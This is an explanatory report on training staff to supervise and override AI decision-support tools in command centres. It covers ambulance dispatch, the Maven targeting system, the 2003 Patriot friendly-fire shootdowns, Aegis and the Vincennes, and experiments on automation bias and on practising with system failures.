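# Training Staff to Supervise and Override AI in Command Centres

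## What supervising an AI decision tool in a command centre involves

A command centre is a room or a staff that gathers information on a changing situation and directs people and resources in response. Ambulance dispatch rooms, police control rooms, hospital operations rooms and military headquarters are examples. Many now use decision-support systems, meaning software that ranks, flags or recommends while a human decides. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42 per cent of American 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Every regional command of the US armed forces uses the Maven Smart System platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

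Staff who supervise an AI decision tool have to judge when to follow it and when to override it. An override is a human decision that replaces or stops what the tool recommended or was about to do. Staff can err by following wrong advice or by rejecting right advice, and training that corrects one error can easily cause the other.

### Two shifts

Ambulance call-takers talk to distressed callers about patients they cannot see. The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018) describes a call from a young woman whose father has fallen and seems to have hit his head. The call-taker calms her and asks for her name, the address and what happened. Meanwhile, software analyses the conversation for key words and phrases, and in the time it takes to send an ambulance, it flags that the man's heart may have stopped. CORDIS's *Artificial intelligence detects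 cardiac arrest in emergency calls* explains that such software draws on thousands of earlier medical interviews and picks up non-verbal patterns as well as words.

After an alert, the call-taker still decides whether to ask about breathing, whether to talk the daughter through chest compressions and how urgently to send help. The call-taker can override the tool by continuing to treat the case as a head injury after an alert, having asked the right questions, or by treating it as a cardiac arrest when no alert appears. The second kind of override is easy to forget because there is no alert on the screen to disagree with.

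In a military operations room, the process has more steps. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them. Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models label possible targets and put a yellow box around each, and analysts review and validate the labels. A user then selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or weapons that could strike it. The user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike and watch the result through the same interface.

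Staff can therefore override Maven by rejecting a label, choosing an asset lower in the ranking or holding back the order. They can also spot a vehicle that Maven has not marked with a box. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in a 2026 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). But the final decision depends on earlier ones. If an analyst has validated a wrong label, the officer who makes the final decision may have few ways left to catch the mistake.

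### Why checking is harder than doing

Both shifts are examples of supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated system and steps in when needed instead of doing the task by hand. A call-taker without software has to collect evidence by asking questions before concluding that a patient is in cardiac arrest. With software, the call-taker can reach the same conclusion from an alert, so collecting the evidence becomes a separate step that takes time, and on an ordinary day nobody notices if it is skipped.

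People who supervise automation tend to monitor it less than the task requires and miss failures, which psychologists call complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment that varied the automation's reliability. People detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people who performed the task manually.

Supervision is hard partly because errors are rare. If software errs on one call in a hundred, a call-taker who handles fifty calls a shift will see an error every two shifts on average, and it will look like all the other outputs. Errors may also occur when staff are least prepared to catch them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports that over-reliance on medical software is most pronounced in ambiguous or uncommon cases, under time pressure, and where the interface encourages users to accept outputs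 by default.

Command centre staff already have little time to make decisions, and organisations often buy AI tools to shorten it further. Cooper said that these tools can turn processes of hours or days into seconds. In exercises with Maven, a US Army corps used about 20 people to match the output of a 2003 targeting cell that had needed some 2,000, which leaves about a hundredth as many people to notice a mistake. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* raises the possibility that busy operators may even stop updating their view of how good the system is and fall back on an earlier impression. Its own experiment could not test this because participants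 had only one task, classifying vessels.

Supervision also depends on what the operator can check the tool's answers against. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies of people who made errors while using automated aids. They found over-reliance even in single tasks, typically in diagnosis, where verifying the system's answer was complicated. Many researchers had believed it arises only when people juggle tasks. The evidence has gaps, as few of the studies tested the effect statistically against a control group, but the pattern fits a dispatch room well, because confirming a suspected cardiac arrest by telephone means getting a frightened relative to describe the patient's breathing.

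### Four possible outcomes

Each piece of advice is right or wrong, and staff either follow or reject it. The absence of an alert also counts as advice, because the system has in effect classed the situation as normal.

| | Staff follow the system | Staff reject the system |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is right** | Correct reliance: the call-taker acts on a true alert | Wrong rejection: the call-taker dismisses a true alert |
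| **The system is wrong** | Wrong reliance: the call-taker acts on a false alert, or does nothing because no alert came | Correct override: the call-taker dismisses a false alert, or acts without one |

The lower left cell contains two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75 per cent shut down that engine, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alert, as when a pilot on autopilot misses a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows.

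Automation bias, which produces many of these errors, is relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. Jovchevski and colleagues add that an error counts as automation bias only if the person had usable evidence against the system. A call-taker who follows a false alert when nothing in the call contradicts it has made an error without showing bias, and no course would have prevented it. They also distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who look at it and still defer to the machine. Teaching staff to check helps only the first group, because the second group already checks.

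Abandoning one's own judgement for the AI's is not always a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI. Switching improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times. Had the experts never deferred, they would have avoided the 38 errors but missed the 29 improvements.

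The failure in the upper right cell is rejecting the tool's corrections. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when people reject a correct recommendation because it comes from a machine. It often begins when people see the system make a mistake. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* attributes the reaction to people expecting automation to be flawless, which leads them to underestimate automation that is good but imperfect. Some distrust is justified. The same article cites research suggesting that an aid less than roughly 70 to 75 per cent reliable can leave people worse off than no aid.

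Training aims for calibrated reliance, which means following a system more where it is more accurate and less where it is less accurate. Suppose dispatch software is right on 95 per cent of calls over a clear line and 70 per cent over a bad one, while the call-taker alone is right on 80 per cent of either. If one call in five comes over a bad line, always following the software gives 90 correct decisions in 100, and always ignoring it gives 80. Following it only on clear lines gives 92. That is a gain of two calls in 100 over always following the software, and a call-taker who misjudges which calls are the hard ones will quickly lose it.

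### Accurate systems and inattentive supervisors

Lyell and Coiera's review found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with variable ones, so better software may not ease the problem. Romeo and Conti (2025) explain in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that accuracy raises trust, and people who think a system is highly reliable often stop evaluating its output critically. From the operator's point of view this is close to reasonable, because every check takes effort, nearly every check confirms the system's output, and other work is waiting. Frequent errors give users reasons to keep checking.

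A more accurate system can be the better choice for a command centre even if it makes staff less attentive. Suppose software makes ten errors in every hundred decisions and staff catch six of them, so four get through. If a new version makes one error per hundred decisions, but staff become so inattentive that they catch one error in ten, fewer than one error per hundred decisions gets through. However, human checking now prevents very few errors, which becomes dangerous when conditions change. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable system that is given an input unlike its training data and makes a confident wrong prediction, which a busy clinician accepts.

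### What an override needs

To override a system well, a person needs knowledge, time, information and authority.

Supervising an AI tool involves knowing where it tends to fail and what a failure looks like. Seattle's fire department began using AI on live medical 911 calls in 2023. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that a warning in a 2019 memo about possible bias linked to accents, disabilities and race went unaddressed. A call-taker who knows of that risk has a reason to probe further when the tool raises no alert for a caller with a strong accent, instead of being reassured by the lack of an alert.

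Supervision also requires time. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors by operators with an unreasonable workload are not automation bias, because those operators never had a real chance to check. They also argue that evidence may be technically available but out of practical reach if finding it takes too long or the system's design hides it.

Staff have authority over an AI tool only if they can disagree with it without putting themselves at risk. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think software that predicts reoffending was particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk. They also describe doctors who fear for their reputations, or even their licences, if they prescribe outside the recommendations of a monitoring system. People in these positions may defer to the software even when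 they know it is wrong. An organisation's rules affect how free its staff are to disagree. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares air defence in the US Army and Navy and finds that, even with the same technology, choices about doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias. The Army had to confront such choices after its Patriot crews killed friendly airmen in 2003.

Training mainly gives staff knowledge. Practice may also help them check faster, and drills may make junior analysts more willing to speak up. But staffing largely determines how much time they have, system design determines what they can look up, and managers determine what happens to someone who wrongly overrides the tool. Training has a mixed record even on the things it can affect. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment with medical students, found that correct alerts dramatically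 reduced prescribing errors. The paper presents verification as the way to keep that benefit without over-reliance, but reports that the interventions tested by then, including ones aimed at verification, had achieved little.

### Literacy, tool training and team drills

AI literacy training, one of several quite different kinds of training in this field, covers how AI systems work in general, where they fail and how to check their output. It is useful partly because it affects how people interpret what a system displays. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations attached to AI advice can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals with low AI literacy. But a general course cannot teach call-takers which calls their own command centre's software gets wrong.

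To supervise an AI decision tool, staff need training on that specific tool. The U.S. Army held a week of instruction for future Maven trainers in February 2026. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said the system was "being fielded so fast" that training had to come as quickly as possible. Such a course can cover the tool's known weaknesses or only how to operate it.

In a team drill, a whole staff uses the tool in a simulated situation. DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield* describes a 2026 exercise in which the US Army's V Corps and allied partners simulated a defence in depth with Maven as a "digital spotter". A drill can expose a weakness that individual lessons miss, such as an analyst doubting a label without the officer who orders the strike hearing about it, but only if something goes wrong during the drill. Failure practice, in which staff work through cases where the system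 is wrong, can be part of a literacy course, a tool course or a team drill. Organisers have to plan it, because a reliable system will seldom produce such cases by itself.

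## Patriot air defence crews after the friendly-fire deaths of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, its software identifies and ranks threats, and a person must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. Three soldiers work in each battery's control station, and a battalion command centre coordinates several batteries. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of the eleven engagements by US Patriot units destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

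*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the problem to the origin of automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and the software is more likely to misclassify what it tracks. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, however, crews needed it against Iraqi Scuds, because people cannot carry out a ballistic missile interception fast enough. The Army was very pleased with the results, and afterwards it reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode.

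### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both airmen. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system detected the aircraft, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time. Its flight path fitted the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

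The crew had very little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for the unencrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The Tornado's encrypted signal had probably failed because of a power fault that the airmen did not know about.

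The Royal Air Force board of inquiry listed crew training among the causes. The US Army had taught Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but its training had focused on generic threats, with little on Iraq's actual weapons or on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

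To override the system, the crew would have had to wait while what looked like a missile approached. That is a lot to ask of anyone, and US investigators found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Jovchevski and colleagues would count the error as automation bias only if the crew had usable evidence against the system, and they had almost none. Training could have taught them that the missile symbol was sometimes wrong, and that a few more seconds of tracking might reveal the error.

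### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, by Hawley's account, the system reported a false ballistic missile track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The Patriot missile switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

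US Central Command described the event differently. According to its summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. Each unit's report made the others "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

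The accounts disagree on whether anyone meant to fire, and the lesson for trainers depends on which is right. If Hawley is right, the director needed to know what the order would do in the mode the batteries were in. If Central Command is right, the crews needed to see that agreement between two batteries was weak evidence, because both used the same kind of radar and software. Either way, the second look that commanders had added after the Tornado shootdown did not work.

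The crews again had little time. An Iraqi Al Samoud missile took three to four minutes to reach its target and an Al Hussein six to seven, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). The same course material estimates that failing to fire at a real missile could kill thousands of people, while firing at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. A crew that accepts those estimates will lean towards firing, however well it understands the software.

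Investigators also disagreed about blame. Hawley recalls that an Army board wanted a general to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, a criticism he thought relied on hindsight. Central Command decided against disciplinary action, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command's investigators found breaches of standard launch procedures.

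### From operators to supervisors

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane commanded Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence. He asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people around the base and watching Patriot crews train.

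*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how the operator's job had changed. Operators of early missile systems dealt with threats by hand, one after another, whereas Patriot operators manage a pool of missiles while a computer carries out much of the engagement. The report uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts regardless of the operator. Semi-automatic Patriot is roughly at step five, where the computer acts on its suggestion if the operator approves. Automatic mode is roughly at step six, where the operator has a limited time to veto. The modes are only about one step apart, but if the crew is distracted, an automatic battery fires at whatever the software has chosen, while a semi-automatic one does not fire.

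The researchers expected supervisors of such systems to lose situational awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what will probably happen next) and to lose hands-on skill through lack of practice. Patriot training did little to prevent either. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, report that the Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills" and objected to giving so lethal a weapon to "crews trained to such a limited standard". Drills suit tasks with a fixed order of steps, such as setting up a launcher. In an air battle, a soldier can perform each step to standard and still not understand the fight. The Patriot crew that shot down an allied Tornado, for example, had followed the procedure.

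Training was also short. Hawley and colleagues estimated from conversations with Patriot experts that a US officer with no experience of the system could qualify to run a control station in about eight months, half of them on the job. An enlisted operator took about nine months, and more than half of the initial 19-week course covered maintenance. Israel took at least 31 months to qualify a Patriot officer for the same job, and the US Federal Aviation Administration took 28 to 40 months to certify an air traffic controller for en route traffic. The US Army's schedule was unusually short by comparison, but these figures do not establish that longer training would have saved the airmen. Hawley and colleagues give no error rates for the three organisations and do not say that the Israeli or the aviation authority's training was the right length.

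Their main recommendations were to give operators a real part in firing decisions and to train them to a much higher standard. To prepare crews for unreliable automation, they wanted the Army to test Patriot until it failed. It would then tell crews frankly how reliable the system was in different situations and why, so that they would rely on it neither too much nor too little.

They also wanted exercises with confusing situations and surprises. Adding the two errors of 2003 to the syllabus would not be enough, because crews would learn to spot them and treat them as one more drill. A scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, since trainees recognise it and start to game it. Instructors should let trainees make mistakes, then explain why each decision was right or wrong. Crews should train together, after a long apprenticeship, so that they learn to share work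 and correct one another.

Hawley and colleagues based this advice on research on expertise and on other high-skill jobs, but did not test it on Patriot crews. They doubted that even well-prepared operators could always tell when to trust the system, and called for experiments. Psychologists have tested practice with system failures more directly, in simulated control rooms.

Ding (2024) does not deny human error, but argues that senior procurement officials' and contractors' decisions about software development were central to how software contributed to the Patriot deaths. The British inquiry supports part of this argument. It found that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were far too broad because they covered weapons from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq had. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel also blamed poor identification systems and the failure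 to combine Patriot's radar data with other sensors. Better training might have helped crews catch the resulting errors, but narrower criteria would have prevented some of them.

### What the Army changed

The fastest response was to take the decision to fire away from the crews. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. This made another friendly-fire death much less likely, but a ballistic missile will often hit before the crew can get permission. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction harmed nobody, and it was still in force when he wrote in 2017.

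Training changed more slowly. The Army accepted that the system is not always right, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to query the system to confirm or disprove its classification of a track. But it did not make training much longer, and it mostly attached the new material to old courses. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient.

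There is little evidence on whether the changes worked, and it suggests that they did not. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred during operational tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when crews met situations they had not trained for. This is what one would expect if crews had only memorised drills for the earlier errors. He gives no counts, though, so the errors may have become rarer. The rest of the war provides no further evidence, because Patriot units did not fire again. The Army had also ignored Hawley's own warnings, so readers may want to discount his pessimism a little.

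### Six skills and seven proposals

Sixteen years after the shootdowns, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, asked 29 Patriot soldiers what still went wrong. The operators, trainers and evaluators ranked eight problems by how badly each could damage a mission, with eight as the worst score. They rated an incomplete understanding of how the system works as the most damaging, with an average of 6.9, followed by failing to take in and combine critical information, at 5.6.

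Automation bias averaged only 3.0, and its most common score was one, the lowest possible. Most soldiers said the Army's constant warnings about firing decisions had ensured that they would not simply go along with the system. Warrant officers, the technical specialists, were more worried about automation bias than others, though the groups were too small for a proper comparison. The low score shows that soldiers had heard the warning, but not that they could act on it. The interviews suggest that an operator who does not know how a fault or a threat in the area affects the display has no particular reason to doubt it, and so follows it without feeling uncritical.

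From the literature and interviews, the researchers identified six skills that supervisors of Patriot need:

- Crew resource management: using all the people and equipment available, by sharing out tasks, communicating and watching for one another's errors.
- Decision-making: reaching a conclusion by deliberation, especially on whether to fire.
- Interpretation: working out what the data mean and telling others.
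- Situational awareness: building a picture of events from the system, the crew and outside units.
- System operation: changing settings while understanding what each change does.
- Vigilance: keeping attention on the display for long periods and noticing changes.

Vigilance is the hardest skill to practise. Patriot operators typically work 12 to 24 hours at a stretch on deployment, but they seldom monitor the system for nearly that long beforehand.

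Drzymala and colleagues then proposed seven changes to training:

1. Evaluators should score the skills directly. They often score outcomes, such as whether a crew destroyed the missile or avoided hitting a friendly aircraft, and a crew can get those right by luck.
2. Instructors should teach why the system does what it does, including its limits. Courses mostly taught and tested which settings to change.
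3. Trainees should form a mental model of the whole command structure early on, so that they know who holds which information and who can authorise what.
4. Teams should practise tracing the "third and fourth order effects" of an action, meaning its remoter consequences. They can do this in scenarios away from the equipment, with time to discuss what might happen.
5. Crews should learn the principles of crew resource management before their air battle exercises. Many were working out how to coordinate by trial and error.
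6. Crew training should specify which data and messages situational awareness depends on, where they come from and how a crew shares them.
7. Soldiers should learn one another's jobs before deployment, because operators inevitably end up covering two roles at once.

The researchers tested none of the seven. The interviews give the clearest support to teaching soldiers why the system behaves as it does, since this addresses the problem they ranked worst. But scoring the skills directly may deserve to come first, because without it the Army would have trouble telling whether the other six had worked.

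### Two services, two doctrines

Supervision takes skill, but a soldier's freedom to use that skill depends on doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight. The US Navy's comparable weapon, Aegis, tracks and shoots down aircraft and missiles from ships and, like Patriot, can fire without human action. CSET compares how the US Army and Navy divide the work between people and machines.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
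|---|---|---|
| **Official preference** | Guidance from 2002 makes automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine favour decisions by people |
| **Identifying a contact** | Software can assign an identity automatically | Several qualified sailors take part, and can identify contacts by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| **Expected attitude** | Trust the system and engage early | Expect parts of the system to fail, and take responsibility for the result |

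Navy crews can also switch on individual automatic identification functions, such as sending IFF queries within one area or clearing weather clutter from the display. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence it.

The Navy's approach would not necessarily have saved the Tornado. A 1991 training manual, which CSET quotes, warned sailors that IFF equipment might be faulty. It told them to send aircraft to check any contact that did not reply, but to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short. The Patriot crew had one minute to decide about a contact that did not reply.

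On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. CSET, summarising later analysis, says that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew reported a descending military aircraft and fired.

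CSET presents the Vincennes case as bias against the automation, the opposite of what happened with Patriot. The outcome fits that description, since the crew acted against correct data, but the cause is less clear. By CSET's own account, the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing, so they may never have considered its information and rejected it. People who expect an attack can misread a screen that they trust completely. If that is what happened, telling the crew to trust Aegis more would have helped little, and practice at reading the display under pressure might have helped more. Ding also discusses the Vincennes and argues that software development choices contributed to the risk there too.

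The Navy researched training for more than ten years after the shootdown. According to Hawley and colleagues, it concluded that Aegis operators had to learn to adapt their decisions to ambiguous situations that drills do not cover, and that ships had to train whole teams as well as individuals. Hawley's team recommended much the same for Patriot crews, who had made the opposite mistake.

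## Control-room experiments that let trainees practise on system failures

Hawley's team recommended practice with unreliable automation, and psychologists have tested this on a small scale. They let some trainees experience failures of a decision aid, told others only that the aid could fail, and compared the two groups when it failed again.

Several of these experiments use AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature within limits, but now and then a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the cause and recommends a repair. The operator can accept the diagnosis at once or first check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading appears only when the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the log shows what each person looked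 at. Operators also have two side tasks, such as writing down the carbon dioxide level every minute, so checking a diagnosis takes time away from other work.

### Practising on wrong diagnoses

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology, including Elin Bahner and Dietrich Manzey, published the first of these training experiments in 2008. All 24 participants knew that the diagnostic aid could fail, but only one group received wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers measured how much of the relevant information people looked up before they accepted a diagnosis. The group that had experienced wrong diagnoses checked more thoroughly than the other group, though still not perfectly.

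The results for commission errors are less clear. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21 per cent of participants, about five people, followed the aid when it later gave a wrong diagnosis. That number is too small to establish whether failure practice reduced errors as well as increasing checking. But those who followed the wrong diagnosis had generally checked less throughout, so it is plausible that more checking would reduce errors.

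Manzey and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the same experiment, describes the preparation. The students practised diagnosing faults by hand for about four hours and had to pass a test before continuing. The researchers told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should always cross-check it. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. All the students then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

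Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail. All 88 had heard the same warning, so the difference comes from having experienced a failure. However, the groups differed by only seven people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those with an early failure looked up 97 per cent of the necessary readings and the others 92 per cent. The early failure also lowered their trust in the aid, and that trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. A manager who uses a trust questionnaire to judge whether staff still check the system could therefore be wrong.

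Of the 11 students who followed the aid's final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped necessary readings, but five had opened them all. When the researchers then stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been, four of these five could not recall them correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

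The researchers call this "looking but not seeing". They had seen signs of it in an earlier experiment with 56 students. Eighteen students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every necessary reading. Students who caught the error spent longer on readings that did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it moved on at their usual pace. An instructor who checks only whether trainees open the right screens would pass many who go on to make the error. A better test is to ask trainees what a reading showed and whether it fits the recommendation.

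### Missed alarms

A decision aid can also fail by raising no alarm. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey examined whether practice with this kind of failure helps, and whether it also makes people more careful about wrong diagnoses. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the instructions. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, one group worked with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the other with an aid that caught all ten. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it began to fail.

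| | Practised on missed alarms | Only told that the aid could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings checked per minute while no alarm was showing** | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| **Failed to notice the first missed fault in time** | 18 per cent | 80 per cent |
| **Failed to notice the second missed fault in time** | 18 per cent | 22 per cent |
| **Share of relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis** | About 60 per cent | About 60 per cent |
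| **Followed the wrong diagnosis** | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Practice greatly reduced omission errors the first time the aid missed a fault. By the second missed fault, the group that had not practised had almost caught up, because they had learned the same lesson from the first. In an ambulance dispatch room, the first failure may lead to a patient's death, which is a strong reason to have it happen in a simulation, where no one is harmed.

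Students who had learned to watch for missed faults accepted the aid's diagnoses, including wrong ones, as readily as everyone else. In the group's first experiment, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more but did not make them monitor the system more closely when no alarm was showing. Bahner and colleagues see an advantage in this, because people who discover that one function is unreliable do not reject the whole system, as someone with algorithm aversion might. But it also means that training has to include failures of every function staff rely on.

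A later experiment on a similar simulation supports this. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours and returned a week later for a three-hour test. Those who had practised on faults the aid had missed showed very high automation bias when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults did, so if trainees have time to practise only one kind of failure, there is a good case for choosing wrong diagnoses.

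Neither of the Berlin training experiments included false alarms. Bahner and colleagues note that research on simple warning systems distinguishes how people respond to an alarm from how they behave when there is none, and that researchers disagree about how independent the two are. Practising on missed cardiac arrests therefore may not make a call-taker any better at recognising a false alert.

### Warnings, instructions to verify and a second person

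Practising on system failures requires a simulator and several hours, while a warning takes a minute. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier used a simplified flight task to test whether measures that need less time and equipment would be enough. Students tracked a target with a joystick while monitoring gauges and a map, and an automated aid prompted them when to respond to an event. They knew that the aid sometimes erred and that the gauges and map were always right.

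*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, first describes an experiment with 80 students that measured how an aid that announced events and gave directives affected performance. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.4, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong directives, although they could have detected each error by glancing at the gauges or map. Over the whole session of 100 events, however, they responded correctly 89 times, compared with 84 for students without the aid. Removing the aid would have prevented these errors but led to more errors on other events.

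The second experiment tested three kinds of instruction on 144 students. The first group was told that they could verify the aid's directives, and the second that they must. The third was also told that they must, and learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong directives, the first group followed an average of 3.8, the second 3.3 and the third 2.6. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Neither an order to verify nor the word "Verify" on the screen beside each directive made much difference by itself. Explaining why people fail to verify helped more, but the third group still followed over 40 per cent of the wrong directives.

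None of the instructions reduced omission errors, although the third group had learned about those too. This may be because a directive on the screen reminds people of the warning, while an event the aid misses gives them no cue. Practice with missed alarms did reduce omission errors in Berlin, so it may be worth the extra time for this kind of failure.

A second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. In half of the sessions, students worked in pairs, and both were responsible for monitoring. But the co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, as a stand-in for navigation and radio work, and the pairs had practised for only five minutes. The result is a good reason not to count a busy colleague as a safeguard, but it is weak evidence about crews who have trained together for months and learned to correct one another, as Hawley's team recommended. Skitka mentions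 a parallel NASA experiment in which two-person crews of professional pilots also showed automation bias, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

Two years after the first Berlin experiments, Manzey co-wrote a review that seems to contradict them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) repeats the point. The statement is accurate if "prevented" means eliminated, since every trained group in these experiments still made some errors. It is too pessimistic as advice to a command centre, because cutting the number of people who follow a wrong diagnosis from nine to two is well worthwhile.

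### Experiments with AI tools

Most recent experiments with AI tools vary the interface or the wording of a message rather than the training, so the Berlin results still seem to lack a close replication. The closest recent work, Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), reports three experiments on warnings in which people diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. People could do this well without the AI, and its errors were easy to see.

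In the first experiment, with 175 students, some participants learned that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time and others that it was right 80 per cent of the time. Those who heard about the errors followed less of the wrong advice. In the second, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced the AI's influence on people's later unaided decisions. In the third, people who used the AI made more errors than a group without it, even though the warning gave some protection. Skitka likewise found that a good warning helps but leaves many errors.

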